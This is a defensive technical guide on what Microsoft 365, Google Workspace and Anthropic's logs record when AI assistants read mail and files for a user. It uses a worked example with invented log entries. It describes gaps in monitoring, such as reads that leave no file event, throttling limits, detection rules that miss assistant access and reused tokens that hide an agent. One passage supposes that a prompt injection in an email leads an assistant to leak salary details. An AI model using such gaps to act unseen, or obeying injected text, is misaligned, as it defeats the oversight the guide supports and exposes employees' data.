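For files, the most direct evidence comes from *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, an August 2025 post by the security company Pistachio. It explains that when a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log shows a CopilotInteraction record instead of the normal FileAccessed event. The post describes this as intended and correct, since the user never opened the file directly.

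*Get Data on how users are accessing/Modifying files stored in SharePoint* (monteiro, 2026), a later thread on Microsoft's support forum, complicates this. An administrator asks how to remove entries from a file-access report that seem to come from services such as Copilot and search. A Microsoft moderator replies that FileAccessed also covers automated work, including Copilot reading content to index it for later searches.

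The two accounts are compatible if Copilot produces FileAccessed events when it indexes files but not when it answers users. Neither is conclusive, because Pistachio's account is more than a year old and the forum reply includes no test results. The moderator suggests using the UserAgent field, which describes the program making a request, to tell Teams from web browsers, but gives no value that would identify Copilot. For now, a FileAccessed event under Dana's name may come from Copilot rather than from her, and Copilot may also have read a file without producing one.

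Microsoft's documentation of Copilot records says that AccessedResources can include an email's ID, but it doesn't say whether the same read also produces MailItemsAccessed. A company can test this by sending a message with a unique phrase to a test mailbox and asking Copilot about it without opening the message. The company should close other mail programs connected to the mailbox during the test, because they might also access the message.

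Elastic's *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client* (2023), a detection rule last updated in September 2026, checks only MailItemsAccessed events. It raises an alert when an application ID appears that did not appear in the previous 14 days, and it excludes a long list of application IDs. If Copilot's reads produce no MailItemsAccessed event, the rule cannot detect them. If they do, the rule might still exclude them because of the ID, or raise one alert when Copilot first appears and no more while people keep using it.

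A rule that raises an alert when someone opens, say, 200 files in an hour has a similar weakness. If someone with Dana's password used Copilot to read 200 files, the count of FileAccessed events could stay at zero. The rule would also have to count each entry in AccessedResources, rather than each record, because one record can list many items.

The Copilot records also have to reach the system that runs the rules. In Microsoft Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, many rules for Microsoft 365 query a table called OfficeActivity. *Control 4.11*, a third-party guide to monitoring Copilot, warns that Copilot records go to a separate table instead, CopilotActivity, and only if the company has enabled a dedicated connector. Microsoft released that connector as a public preview in February 2026 and charges for the data it brings in.

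Another table, CloudAppEvents, can receive Copilot activity through Microsoft's Defender security products. Microsoft's *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025) notes that this table does not contain prompts, responses or matches with data-protection policies. An analyst can use it to notice unusual activity but has to open activity explorer to read the conversation. If a search for Copilot activity returns nothing, the analyst should first check that the records go to the table being searched.

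## What do Microsoft's mail and API logs record when an outside assistant connects?

An outside assistant that reads mail through Microsoft Graph uses the same sign-in, mailbox and file services as any other connected program, so its activity can appear in those services' ordinary logs. With the right settings, a company can find out which application opened which of Dana's messages, and when. These logs don't contain her prompt or the assistant's answer. The log of individual Graph requests is off by default, so a company that turns it on after an incident probably won't have a record of the requests involved.

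### Dana's request in the logs

Suppose Dana uses an assistant with delegated permissions, such as Claude through Anthropic's connector. Her request could leave the following records.

| Step | Log | Key fields | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator approves the assistant | Unified audit log; Entra's list of grants | Application, scopes | What employees will ask it to do |
| Dana connects her account | Entra interactive sign-in log | User, application, device, session identifier | Whether she goes on to use it |
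| The assistant's server gets a token for Graph | Entra non-interactive sign-in log | User, application, session and token identifiers | Whether Dana is at her desk |
| The assistant searches for the supplier's emails | Graph activity log | Request address, application ID, scopes, token identifier | Which results came back |
| It opens four emails | Unified audit log (MailItemsAccessed); Graph activity log | Message IDs, user, application ID | Whether it used the text |
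| It opens the contract | Unified audit log (file event); Graph activity log | File, user, token identifier | How much of the file it used |
| It sends Priya the summary | Unified audit log (Send); Graph activity log | User, time, response code | Whether Dana approved the wording |

### Consent and sign-in

The unified audit log has a "Set delegation entry" event, which Microsoft defines as an update to an application's authentication permission. If an administrator approved the assistant for the whole company in March, Dana's request in October adds no consent event. The March event may have expired by then, even though the grant is still in force. An investigator should check the current grants in Entra as well as the log.

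Entra divides sign-ins among several logs. In an interactive sign-in, the user takes part, for example by entering a password. In a non-interactive sign-in, an application gets a token for the user without the user's involvement, for example by using a refresh token. If Dana connected the assistant on 1 September and never had to sign in again, the interactive log for 5 October would have no entry for it. The non-interactive log could have one for each new token. The connector's on-behalf-of exchange is probably recorded there too, because Dana sees no sign-in page when it happens.

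A company with an Entra P1 or P2 licence can see the past 30 days of Entra activity data, while the unified audit log keeps its records for 180 days by default. If an investigation started in December, the events from Dana's mailbox would still be in the audit log, but the matching Entra sign-ins would be gone unless the company had exported them.

### What MailItemsAccessed records

Exchange Online writes a MailItemsAccessed event when a program accesses mail through POP, IMAP, MAPI, Exchange Web Services, ActiveSync or REST. Graph is a REST interface, so the log should include an assistant's reads through Graph. Microsoft distinguishes two types of access.

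**Sync access** means a mail program copies a folder's messages to a computer. Exchange records this only for the desktop versions of Outlook for Windows and Mac, and it writes one event for the folder rather than one for each message. If an intruder synced the folder, Microsoft advises assuming that every message in it is compromised.

**Bind access** means that a program accesses an individual message. The record contains the message's InternetMessageId, which an investigator can use to find the email.

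An assistant that uses Graph should produce bind records. An assistant on Dana's computer might instead read the copies that Outlook has downloaded. The mailbox log could then contain a sync event from Outlook but no record of the messages the assistant opened, because Exchange cannot audit offline reading.

The record below is invented and shortened. Its field names come from Microsoft's investigation guide and its reference page for Exchange audit records.

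```
CreationTime:      2026-10-05T09:14:10
Operation:         MailItemsAccessed
MailAccessType:    Bind
UserId:            dana@example.com
MailboxOwnerUPN:   dana@example.com
ClientIPAddress:   198.51.100.20
ClientAppId:       example-assistant-id
SessionId:         session-1
OperationCount:    4
Folders:
  Inbox\Suppliers
    InternetMessageId: invoice-1@supplier.example
    (three more messages)
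```

UserId doesn't separate Dana from the assistant, but ClientAppId should identify the assistant's application. ClientInfoString, which describes the program and protocol, may also help. Microsoft gives example values for Outlook on the web, ActiveSync, IMAP, POP and Exchange Web Services but none for Graph, so a company has to look up the value in its own records. The company should also check whether the network address belongs to the assistant's vendor or to Microsoft, since Graph sits between the assistant and the mailbox.

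#### Grouping and duplicates

Exchange combines all bind access within a two-minute interval into one record if the context, which includes the user, network address, program and session, is the same. If the assistant opens Dana's four emails within two minutes, the log gains one record with an OperationCount of 4. An analyst who counts records would underestimate how much the assistant read. Microsoft's sample record also has no separate time for each message, so the order of access within the interval may be lost.

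Exchange also doesn't log repeated access to the same message in the same context within an hour. If the assistant opens an invoice at 09:14 and again at 09:50, the second access leaves no record. Exchange would write a new record if Dana opened the invoice in Outlook at 09:50, because the context is different, and this helps an investigator tell her access from the assistant's.

#### Accessed but not necessarily read

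Microsoft says Exchange records access to a message even when nothing indicates that anyone read it. When an assistant connects, this event is good evidence that a program requested the message, but it doesn't show whether the language model processed the text or whether any of it reached Dana.

Microsoft's guide also doesn't explain how Exchange logs a Graph search that returns only subject lines and short previews. A company can test this by having the assistant list several messages in a test mailbox and then open one. If the log includes all the listed messages, an entry may mean only that a message appeared in search results.

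### Does recording still stop after 1,000 events?

An assistant that read a large mailbox could once have caused a gap in this log. Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts*, as it stood in June 2024, describes a limit of 1,000 MailItemsAccessed records per mailbox in less than 24 hours. Once a mailbox exceeded it, Exchange stopped recording bind access for the next 24 hours but still recorded sync access and other mailbox actions. Microsoft said the limit affected fewer than 1% of mailboxes. It told investigators to look for the IsThrottled flag and to assume that an intruder could have taken all the mail during the gap.

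The limit may no longer exist. The April 2026 and May 2026 versions of Microsoft's guide omit both the limit and the instruction to check the flag, without stating that the limit was removed. Elastic's *M365 Exchange Mailbox Items Accessed Excessively* (2025), a detection rule last updated on 21 September 2026, still describes the limit. This is weak evidence that the limit remains, because a rule can harmlessly keep checking for an obsolete flag. Microsoft's deletion of the text is better evidence that the limit is gone, but only a test could confirm it.

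The sources also differ on what Exchange counted. Microsoft's older guide refers to audit records, Elastic to mailbox items, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Report MailItemsAccessed Audit Events* (2020) to bind events, each of which is access to one message.

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to summarise 6,000 emails, and it opens 50 a minute. If the limit applied to messages, the assistant would reach it after 20 minutes. The log would omit the remaining 5,000 messages, along with any that Dana or an intruder opened individually during the next 24 hours.

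If the limit applied to records, the assistant would produce only about 60 in those two hours, one for each two-minute interval. Even if it worked all day, it would stay below 1,000:

24 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 2 minutes = 720 records

This calculation assumes a single context and one record per interval, however many messages the record contains. An assistant that sent requests from several network addresses could produce more records. With ten addresses in constant use, it would reach 1,000 records in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

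A company can have an assistant open 1,500 messages in a test mailbox and count the different message IDs in the log. If all 1,500 appear, Exchange is not enforcing a 1,000-message limit, although it could still be limiting the number of records.

Investigators should still check for IsThrottled, but some of the older instructions no longer work. They include Search-MailboxAuditLog, a command for the separate mailbox audit log, which receives no new data, according to Microsoft's *Retirement of Search-MailboxAuditLog and New-MailboxAuditLogSearch Cmdlets by End of 2025*. The replacement is Search-UnifiedAuditLog.

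### Searches

Exchange can record the words a user searches for, but an administrator has to turn this on for each user. A single command enables search events for both Exchange and SharePoint. The sample results in Petri's *New Crucial Audit Events Added to Office 365*, from October 2020, include searches such as "project moca" and "london jobs", with the time, user and client.

Dana's assistant might not produce a search event even with this setting on. Microsoft defines the Exchange event as a person searching a mailbox in Outlook or the Windows 10 Mail app, which doesn't seem to include a program searching through Graph. It defines the SharePoint event more broadly, as a user searching the organisation's SharePoint sites. A company should test both events by having the assistant search for a unique term.

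The Graph activity log may contain the missing search terms, because a program can include them in the request address, for example `/me/messages?$search="September invoice"`. One of the sample queries in ShivaP's post removes everything after the question mark to make addresses easier to compare, so an analyst looking for search terms would need to leave that step out. Graph also has a general search address, `/search/query`, which takes the terms in the body of the request. The log doesn't include the body, so it would record the assistant's search but not the terms.

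### Sent messages

By default, Exchange logs a Send event for new messages, replies and forwards. If the assistant sends the summary from Dana's own mailbox, this is the event to look for. If it uses a shared mailbox or a colleague's, the event may be SendAs or SendOnBehalf instead.

In the Graph activity log, a sent email can appear as a request whose address ends in `/sendMail`, with response code 202. ShivaP notes that this code means the email was successfully submitted to the server, but doesn't confirm that it was delivered. Graph has other addresses for replies, forwards and saved drafts, so searching only for `/sendMail` would miss some messages.

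An investigator can't tell from either log whether Dana saw the email before it went out. The header that Anthropic's connector adds could show that the assistant initiated the message, but checking it would require a copy of the email.

### Licences and settings

Before 2024, Microsoft logged MailItemsAccessed, Send and search events only for users with Audit (Premium). In 2024, it extended this logging to Standard users and planned to finish the rollout by mid-September. The *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains how organisations can enable the expanded logs and use them to detect intrusions.

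| Event or log | On by default? | Licence or setting |
|---|---|---|
| MailItemsAccessed | Yes | Office 365 or Microsoft 365 E3 or E5 |
| Send | Yes | Audit (Standard), with default mailbox settings |
| Exchange and SharePoint searches | No | Audit (Standard), plus a command for each user |
| AttachmentAccess | No | An administrator adds it to the mailbox's audited actions |
| Graph activity log | No | Entra P1 or P2, an Azure subscription and a diagnostic setting |

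If the supplier had attached the contract to an email, the log under the default settings could show that the assistant accessed the email but would contain no separate AttachmentAccess event for the contract.

Premium still adds the sensitivity label to MailItemsAccessed, according to *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024). With Standard, an investigator would have to find the labels of the four emails separately.

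Older custom settings can keep these events out of the log. If an administrator manually chose which actions to audit in Dana's mailbox, Microsoft does not add new ones automatically. The mailbox's DefaultAuditSet property should list Owner, Admin and Delegate. An administrator can also exempt an account from mailbox auditing, and the command Get-MailboxAuditBypassAssociation shows whether an account is exempt.

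The AuditEnabled property is less helpful because it displays "True" even if auditing is off for the mailbox. Microsoft's advice about it is also inconsistent. In 2024, arishojaswi told administrators to set it to true for every Standard user, whatever value it displayed, but Microsoft's current page on mailbox auditing says the organisation-wide default ignores the property. An administrator can check whether events are arriving by opening a test message in one mailbox of each licence type and then searching the log.

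### Graph activity logs

The Graph activity log records requests to Microsoft Graph, including requests for mail and files. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Graph Activity Logs Hit General Availability* (2024) reports that the log became generally available on 11 April 2024 and covers Microsoft's own applications, outside applications and those a company builds itself. The entry for one of Dana's emails might include these fields, again with invented values and a shortened address.

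```
TimeGenerated:       2026-10-05T09:14:08
AppId:               example-assistant-id
UserId:              dana-object-id
IPAddress:           198.51.100.20
RequestMethod:       GET
RequestUri:          /v1.0/me/messages/message-1
ResponseStatusCode:  200
ResponseSizeBytes:   48210
Scopes:              Mail.Read Mail.Send Files.Read.All
SessionId:           session-1
SignInActivityId:    token-7
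```

GET means the assistant asked for data, and code 200 means the request succeeded. A code of 403 would mean Graph refused the request, which could reveal an attempt to open something outside Dana's rights. The Scopes field lists everything the token allows, so Mail.Send appears in this entry even though the assistant was only reading. For an application permission, the entry lists the permission under Roles, and the UserId field is empty.

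The log leaves out the text of the request and the response. If the assistant requests a list of messages, the entry contains the request address and the response size but not the messages returned. A large response suggests the assistant received a lot of data, and MailItemsAccessed may then identify the messages.

Searches of the Graph log also need to allow for different URL paths. ShivaP's query for mail access looks for `/users/` and `/messages`. It could miss requests from an assistant acting for Dana, which may use `/me/`, Graph's abbreviation for the signed-in user, instead of `/users/`.

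The address for the contract might contain an item ID and end in `/content`. ShivaP warns that an analyst can't identify the file from this ID and suggests matching the request with events in the CloudAppEvents table. The analyst can also check the SharePoint audit record. Some requests use the file's path instead of an ID, and their addresses may include the file's name.

A successful request for a file normally returns code 302, which redirects the assistant to a temporary download link. The Graph entry then shows that the assistant received the link, but a file event in SharePoint's log would be stronger evidence that the assistant used it.

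#### Setup and cost

The company has to send Graph activity logs to a destination such as Azure Log Analytics, where analysts can search them. Microsoft estimates about 15 GiB of log data a month for a tenant with 1,000 users and 1,200 GiB for one with 100,000. The diagnostic setting can't limit collection to one assistant, but the company can reduce its Log Analytics costs by filtering the data as it arrives.

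Log entries usually arrive within 30 minutes but can take up to two hours, so an analyst who checks at 09:20 may find nothing about requests made at 09:14. The log covers only the company's own tenant, so it can't show what the same assistant did for the vendor's other customers.

### Joining the logs

Microsoft puts shared identifiers in access tokens and copies them into several logs. *Strengthen identity threat detection and response with linkable token identifiers* (IdentityHelper, 2025) announced that the feature was generally available on 21 July 2025. Microsoft's mapping from August 2026 shows that the field names differ between logs.

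| Identifier | Entra sign-in log | Graph activity log | Exchange audit record | SharePoint audit record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | User ID | UserId | TokenObjectId | UserObjectId |
| Session | Session ID | SessionId | SessionID or AADSessionId | AADSessionId |
| Token | Unique Token Identifier | SignInActivityId | UniqueTokenId | UniqueTokenId |

The token identifier belongs to one access token. The session identifier covers all tokens from the same interactive sign-in, including those an application gets later with a refresh token.

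An investigator could start with the Graph entry above and search the sign-in logs for token-7. The search has to include non-interactive sign-ins and should begin well before 09:14, because the assistant may have received the token up to an hour earlier. With Anthropic's connector, the matching entry should be the on-behalf-of exchange.

The session identifier may then match the sign-in from the day Dana connected the assistant. Microsoft doesn't say whether the identifier stays the same through the on-behalf-of exchange, so a company should test this too. If Dana connected on 1 September, that sign-in would also be more than 30 days old by 5 October, so the company might need its own exported copy of the record.

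The link to the mailbox is less certain. Microsoft warns that the shared identifiers are missing from some aggregated Exchange entries, and MailItemsAccessed records are aggregated. Microsoft's sample MailItemsAccessed record has a SessionId but no token identifier. Its Exchange walkthrough demonstrates the identifiers by changing a mailbox's size limit, so it doesn't show whether they are recorded when messages are opened.

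If the token identifier is missing, an investigator can compare ClientAppId in the mailbox record with AppId in the Graph log, then check the user and time. Several Graph requests may correspond to one mailbox record because of the two-minute grouping. Even a matching token does not link a record to a single question from Dana, because the assistant may use the same token when she asks about the invoice at 09:14 and about a holiday rota at 09:40.

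## What do Google Workspace and the assistants' own vendors record?

Google Workspace divides the evidence of a request like Dana's among several logs. The Gemini log shows that she used Google's built-in assistant, and the Gmail and Drive logs can identify the messages and files it opened. A fourth log covers OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an application access to her data without sharing her password. Google's field lists for these four logs don't include prompt text.

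If Dana uses an outside assistant, its vendor may have that text. Anthropic lets some business customers retrieve it, but an investigator may be able to match it to Google's records only by user and time.

### Dana's request through Gemini

Suppose Dana's company uses Google Workspace, and she asks Gemini to compare the supplier's emails with the contract and send Priya a summary.

| Step | Log and event | Item named? | Application named? | User named? |
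|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana types her request | Gemini log: feature utilization | No | Yes, the Workspace service | Yes |
| Gemini searches her mail | Gmail has no search event | No | No | No |
| It reads four emails | Gmail log: message content accessed | Yes | Yes, Gemini | Yes, as mailbox owner |
| It opens the contract | Drive log: item content accessed | Yes, with one exception | Yes | Yes |
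| It sends the summary | Gmail log: send | Yes | Unclear | Yes, as sender |

The Gemini log is less detailed than Microsoft's CopilotInteraction record. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the user, the service, the type of action and the device, but no field for the email or file involved. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* gives the values that a program can retrieve. An invented entry for Dana might contain the following:

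```
actor:           dana@example.com
event:           feature_utilization
app_name:        gmail
action:          conversation
event_category:  active_conversations
feature_source:  side_panel
```

If Dana used the separate Gemini app instead, the action could be `classic_use_case_gemini`, which covers anything a user does there. Gemini also produces some summaries and suggestions unprompted. Google categorizes activity as "inactive" when it doesn't consider the user to be actively engaging with Gemini, so a count of Dana's requests should exclude those entries.

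The Gmail log records much of what the Gemini log omits. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced a "message content accessed" event for messages that Gemini reads on a user's behalf. The client type is "API", and Google gives the application name as "Gemini or Gemini for Workspace". This could be one value or two, so a search should match any name containing "Gemini". The log also has fields for the message ID and subject line, which could identify Dana's four emails.

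The Drive log has a similar event for files, "item content accessed". Google's *Drive log events* explains that Gemini triggers this event only when it reads content outside the file the user has open in Drive for web. If Dana opened the contract there and asked Gemini to summarise it, the Drive log could contain her View event but no separate event for Gemini. The Gemini log might show the action `ask_about_this_file` at about the same time, but it wouldn't identify the file, so the investigator would have to infer that it was the contract.

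It is also unclear whether the log would show that Gemini sent the email to Priya. The Gmail log has a "By an agent" field, but Google's *Gmail log events* says message delivery events do not support details about agents. The Gemini log has an action called `user_confirmed_tools_operation`, which may be a clue. Its name suggests a user approved a step, but Google doesn't describe the action, so a company would need to test what triggers it.

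Google stores Gemini conversations separately from these logs. According to Google's privacy hub, administrators decide whether the Gemini app saves prompts and responses and for how long, up to 36 months. Gemini Notebook, which works with files that users upload, does not keep prompts and responses after the session ends.

### The same request through an outside assistant

An outside assistant leaves a different set of records because Dana has to authorise it and it calls Google's APIs.

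| Step | Log and event | Item named? | Application named? | User named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana connects the assistant | OAuth log: grant | No, only the scopes | Yes | Yes |
| It searches her mail | OAuth log: API call | No | Yes | Yes |
| It reads four emails | OAuth log: API call; probably the Gmail log too | Only in the Gmail log | Yes | Yes |
| It opens the contract | Drive log: item content accessed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
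| It sends the summary | Gmail log: send; OAuth log: API call | Only in the Gmail log | Yes, in the OAuth log | Yes |

The API call event shows which application called which method on whose behalf. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* also lists a field for the size of the response, but none for message IDs, file IDs or search terms. An investigator could see that the assistant requested a list of Dana's messages, but not what it was searching for.

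According to Google's *OAuth log events*, only customers with Enterprise Standard or Plus, Education Standard or Plus, or Cloud Identity Premium get these events. On other editions, the OAuth log can show that Dana connected the assistant but not each call it made afterwards. The log can also record refused connections and the reason, such as an administrator's block. A company can use those entries to find employees who have tried to connect an assistant it doesn't allow.

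For the four emails, it matters whether Gmail logs the same access event for outside applications as it does for Gemini. Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery* defines event type 33 as an application accessing a message on a user's behalf, without mentioning Gemini, and the log has a field for an outside application's OAuth client ID. Both suggest that Gmail logs reads by outside applications, but Google promised the event only for Gemini in its 2025 announcement. A company can check by having the assistant open a known message in a test mailbox and then looking for the event in the log.

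When an application reads a file through a Google API, Google Drive logs "item content accessed" instead of a View or Download event. The entry can include the file's title and ID, the application's client ID and the API method. A detection rule that counts only views and downloads would miss an assistant that reads files this way. Drive also records searches made through its public API, including the search terms.

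When someone outside a company views one of its files, Google logs the event for that company, not for the viewer's employer. If the supplier kept the contract in its own Drive and shared it with Dana, the record of her assistant's access would probably be in the supplier's log.

Google's newer fields for agents are easy to misread. The OAuth log currently records the agent's product only for flows built in Workspace Studio, Google's tool for automating tasks, so "By an agent: False" is weak evidence that Dana acted without an outside assistant. The "User approved" field contains either "True" or nothing, so a blank doesn't prove that she refused or that nobody asked her. The "Impersonation" field in the Drive log is more useful, since "True" means the application used domain-wide delegation and Dana may never have connected it.

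### Delays, deletions and retention

Gmail, Drive and Gemini events usually become available within a couple of minutes, but OAuth events can take a few hours. An analyst who responds quickly to an alert from the Gmail log may therefore find no matching API call yet. Google's *Data retention and lag times* also warns that, in rare cases, Google might not report an event at all.

Google keeps all four logs for six months, and administrators can't shorten that period or delete entries. However, the console can't search for data in messages that someone has deleted from Trash. If the assistant deleted one of the supplier's emails and someone then emptied the Trash, a later search might not find the access event. A company that regularly copies its Gmail events to another system wouldn't have to rely on that search.

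### Google and Microsoft compared

| Question | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the built-in assistant's own log list the items it used? | No | Yes |
| Do the ordinary mail logs show its reads? | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Do the ordinary file logs show its reads? | Yes, except for a file open in Drive for web | Probably not when it answers a user |
| Does the assistant's log identify the device? | Yes | No |
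| Can the company log an outside assistant's API calls? | Yes, on certain editions | Yes, after setting up the Graph activity log |
| Does that API log identify the item requested? | No | Sometimes, in the request address |
| Can the company see search terms? | In Drive, yes; Gmail has no search event | Sometimes, with extra settings |

Investigators have to combine Google Workspace's Gemini, Gmail and Drive logs to learn what the built-in assistant read. A detection rule based on mail and file events is more likely to detect Gemini than Copilot, if the rule includes the two content access events.

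### What Anthropic lets customers retrieve

Anthropic offers two main records to companies that use Claude. The simpler is a downloadable audit log covering the past 180 days. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* says the log contains identifiers for chats but not their titles or content. It could help show that Dana had a conversation, but not what she asked.

The second is the Compliance API, which security software can query directly. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes an Activity Feed of individual events, along with access to chats, files and transcripts of longer sessions. A company needs the Enterprise plan to retrieve conversations. The Team plan isn't listed as eligible for the API.

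#### The Activity Feed

An Activity Feed entry can include Dana's email address, her network address, the time and an event such as the creation of a chat. Anthropic makes most entries available within a minute and keeps them for six years. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* explains that recording starts only when the company first enables the API, and that Anthropic doesn't add earlier activity. If someone turns the API off, Anthropic records that change but almost nothing else until it is turned on again, according to the *Compliance API FAQ*.

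Some entries are ambiguous. The actor type `user_actor` normally means that a signed-in user acted, but Anthropic also uses it for some of its own background processes. `claude_chat_viewed` means that an app loaded a chat, possibly in the background without anyone looking at it. The feed records no deletion event when the company's retention policy deletes a chat. An investigator might therefore find an entry for Dana's chat years later and be unable to retrieve the conversation.

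Since 24 September 2026, the feed has also omitted file names, including from older entries. An investigator can look up a file's name by its ID, but only while the file still exists.

#### Transcripts and connector calls

The transcripts are much closer to what an investigator needs. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Cowork, its agent for general office tasks, they include prompts, responses and the content of tool calls. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says the tool calls include the MCP calls that connectors make. A transcript could therefore contain both Dana's instruction and the assistant's request for the supplier's emails.

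Anthropic's record might still not identify each email that Claude retrieves. Anthropic lists identifiers for the session and for each message in the conversation, but not for retrieved emails and files. Their identifiers would appear only if the connector included them in its tool calls or results. For ordinary Claude chats, Anthropic says it provides conversation content, uploaded files and projects, but it doesn't mention tool calls. A company can ask Claude to open a known email in a test account, then check whether the chat record includes the tool call and the email's ID.

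#### Cowork and other products

Anthropic's Compliance API now includes Cowork on the desktop, web and mobile apps, so older advice about Cowork is partly wrong. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* said that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports excluded Cowork activity, and it told companies not to enable Cowork for regulated work. The announcement of the Compliance API change doesn't mention audit logs or data exports, so a company should not assume that they now include Cowork.

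The March page also said that Cowork stored conversation history on users' computers. If an investigator needs a Cowork session from early 2026, the only copy may be on the employee's computer.

The Compliance API also covers sessions in Claude in Chrome, a browser agent. This is especially useful because Gmail may not distinguish a browser agent's actions from Dana's. However, Anthropic captures sessions on a user's computer only while the user is signed in with their Claude Enterprise account. If Dana used a personal account, the company's Compliance API would have no transcript.

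Other gaps depend on where the model runs. Anthropic's announcement of the coverage of Cowork and Claude Code excluded sessions run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, as well as Claude Code on the web. A company that runs the Claude desktop app with a model from one of those providers should arrange its own logging. Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* says that the Compliance API does not log users' interactions with the model on Anthropic's developer platform, so a company that builds an agent there should also arrange its own logging.

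Cowork and Claude Code can also send events to the company's own collector through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring data. These events can include prompts, responses and details about the computer. Anthropic recommends the Compliance API for retrieving conversations, but a company can use it alongside OpenTelemetry.

Companies that use OpenAI's ChatGPT or another outside assistant should also ask their vendor which plans provide conversation text, whether it includes connector calls and retrieved items, and which apps are missing from the records.

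### Matching the vendor's record with Google's

An investigator needs both Google's logs and Anthropic's transcript. The transcript can show that Dana asked for a comparison of the contract with the September invoice, which Google's logs cannot. Google's logs can show that an application opened the contract, and they are independent evidence of which data Google provided. They may also be the only evidence if Dana connected a personal Claude account or if an intruder used a stolen token without going through Claude.

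The field lists from Google and Anthropic don't include a shared identifier for a request. Network addresses may not help match the records either, because Anthropic's feed records the address of Dana's own device, while Google would normally record the address of the connector's server. That leaves her email address and the time for matching the two sets of records.

Email addresses and times both need care when comparing the two logs. If the company has changed Dana's email address, Google's console won't return events under the old one. The console also displays times in the investigator's local time zone, while Anthropic's sample entries use UTC. On 5 October, an investigator in London would see 10:14 in Google's console and 09:14 in Anthropic's feed for the same moment.

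#### A worked example

Suppose Dana gives her request to Cowork, which can read her Gmail through a connector. She has a second Cowork session sorting her unread mail. The entries below are invented, with times in UTC, on the assumption that Gmail logs reads by outside applications.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Anthropic, session A | Dana asks for the invoice comparison |
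| 09:14:06 | Anthropic, session A | Claude calls a tool to open the supplier's emails |
| 09:14:07 | Gmail | Claude accesses invoice email 1 |
| 09:14:08 | Gmail | Claude accesses invoice email 2 |
| 09:14:10 | Gmail | Claude accesses invoice email 3 |
| 09:14:11 | Anthropic, session B | Claude makes its first tool call, to open unread emails |
| 09:14:12 | Gmail | Claude accesses invoice email 4 |
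| 09:14:13 | Gmail | Claude accesses "Salary review" |

If the clocks agree, the first three emails belong to session A, because session B hadn't opened anything yet. The last two could belong to either session.

An investigator might match each Gmail entry to any tool call in the previous ten seconds. Invoice email 4 and "Salary review" would then match both sessions. With a five-second limit, both emails would match only session B, which is probably wrong for invoice email 4, because Dana had asked for it in session A.

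The subject line helps show which session opened the invoice, but not which one opened "Salary review". Session B could have opened it while sorting her mail, or session A could have if one of the supplier's emails contained a prompt injection. The difference matters because session A later sent Priya a summary, which might have included salary details.

The tool calls could resolve this if they contain message IDs. Gmail's log uses the ID from the email's header, so if the connector uses a different ID, the investigator has to find the email and compare the two IDs. If neither transcript mentions "Salary review", a third session or another program using the same authorisation may have opened the email.

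A company can prepare for this by running one request at a time in a test account and measuring the delay between each tool call and the matching Gmail entry. Investigators could then use the measured delays to choose a better time limit, although they might still be unable to separate two sessions by time if both open mail in the same second.

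## When does an assistant's activity look like the user's own?

An assistant's activity looks like the user's own when every field in the log would be the same whichever of them had acted. Under delegated permissions, the actor field names the user in either case, so an investigator has to rely on the other fields, mainly the application ID. Those fields usually identify an assistant built into the office suite or connected through an API, but usually not an agent working in the user's own browser or mail program.

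The difference affects what the company does next. If an intruder used Dana's account to open the supplier's contract, she needs a password reset, but if her assistant opened it without her asking, the company needs to change the assistant.

South says an agent's logged calls look like the user's own because of impersonation, in which the agent presents itself to a service as the user. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a post by Auth0, which sells identity software, makes a similar point about traditional audit logs. This is true of the actor field but not always of the whole log entry, because several Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace logs can also identify the application.

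### The same search by Dana and by an assistant

The two entries below are invented and use simplified field names. They are shown as if one log recorded both searches. An asterisk marks each field that differs.

```
Dana searches in webmail:
  time=09:14:07  user=dana@example.com  action=search
  query="September invoice"
  *app=webmail               *ip=203.0.113.24
  *client=Chrome-Windows     *session=session-3

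An assistant searches for her through an API:
  time=09:14:07  user=dana@example.com  action=search
  query="September invoice"
  *app=example-assistant-id  *ip=198.51.100.20
  *client=server-program     *session=session-1
```

A summary report with only the time, user and action would make an assistant's search look identical to the user's own, so an investigator should export the full entries. In Microsoft 365, the two searches might be in different logs.

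If the assistant had used Dana's own browser, its entry could match hers in all four marked fields.

### What separates them on each route

| Clue | Built into the suite | Outside service through an API | Agent with its own account | Agent in Dana's browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application ID | Strong, if the suite logs the assistant's access | Strong | Strong | None |
| Network address | Weak | Useful | Useful | None |
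| Client description | Weak | Useful | Useful | Usually none |
| Token type | Weak | Weak | Strong with application permissions | None |
| Timing and volume | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak, but often the only clue |
| Overall | Good | Good | Good for the agent, poor for the person behind it | Poor |

The application ID is the best clue because the service takes it from the token. The client description is text that a program sends about itself, and one program can copy another's.

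Even the application ID can mislead. Petri describes Microsoft's Family of Client IDs, a group of applications that can reuse one another's tokens. An agent that obtains one of these tokens could appear in the log as an ordinary Microsoft application.

Network addresses can help distinguish the assistant's activity from the user's when the assistant runs somewhere else. Auth0 points out that a person and her agent may not share an address or a device. But an unfamiliar address could also belong to an intruder, so the company needs to know which addresses the assistant's vendor uses. With a local connector, the assistant's requests come from Dana's own address, so the address doesn't distinguish them from hers.

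The type of token is less helpful for telling Dana and the assistant apart, because under delegated permissions both use tokens in her name. The assistant often gets its tokens through non-interactive sign-ins, but Outlook can also use these to renew its access in the background.

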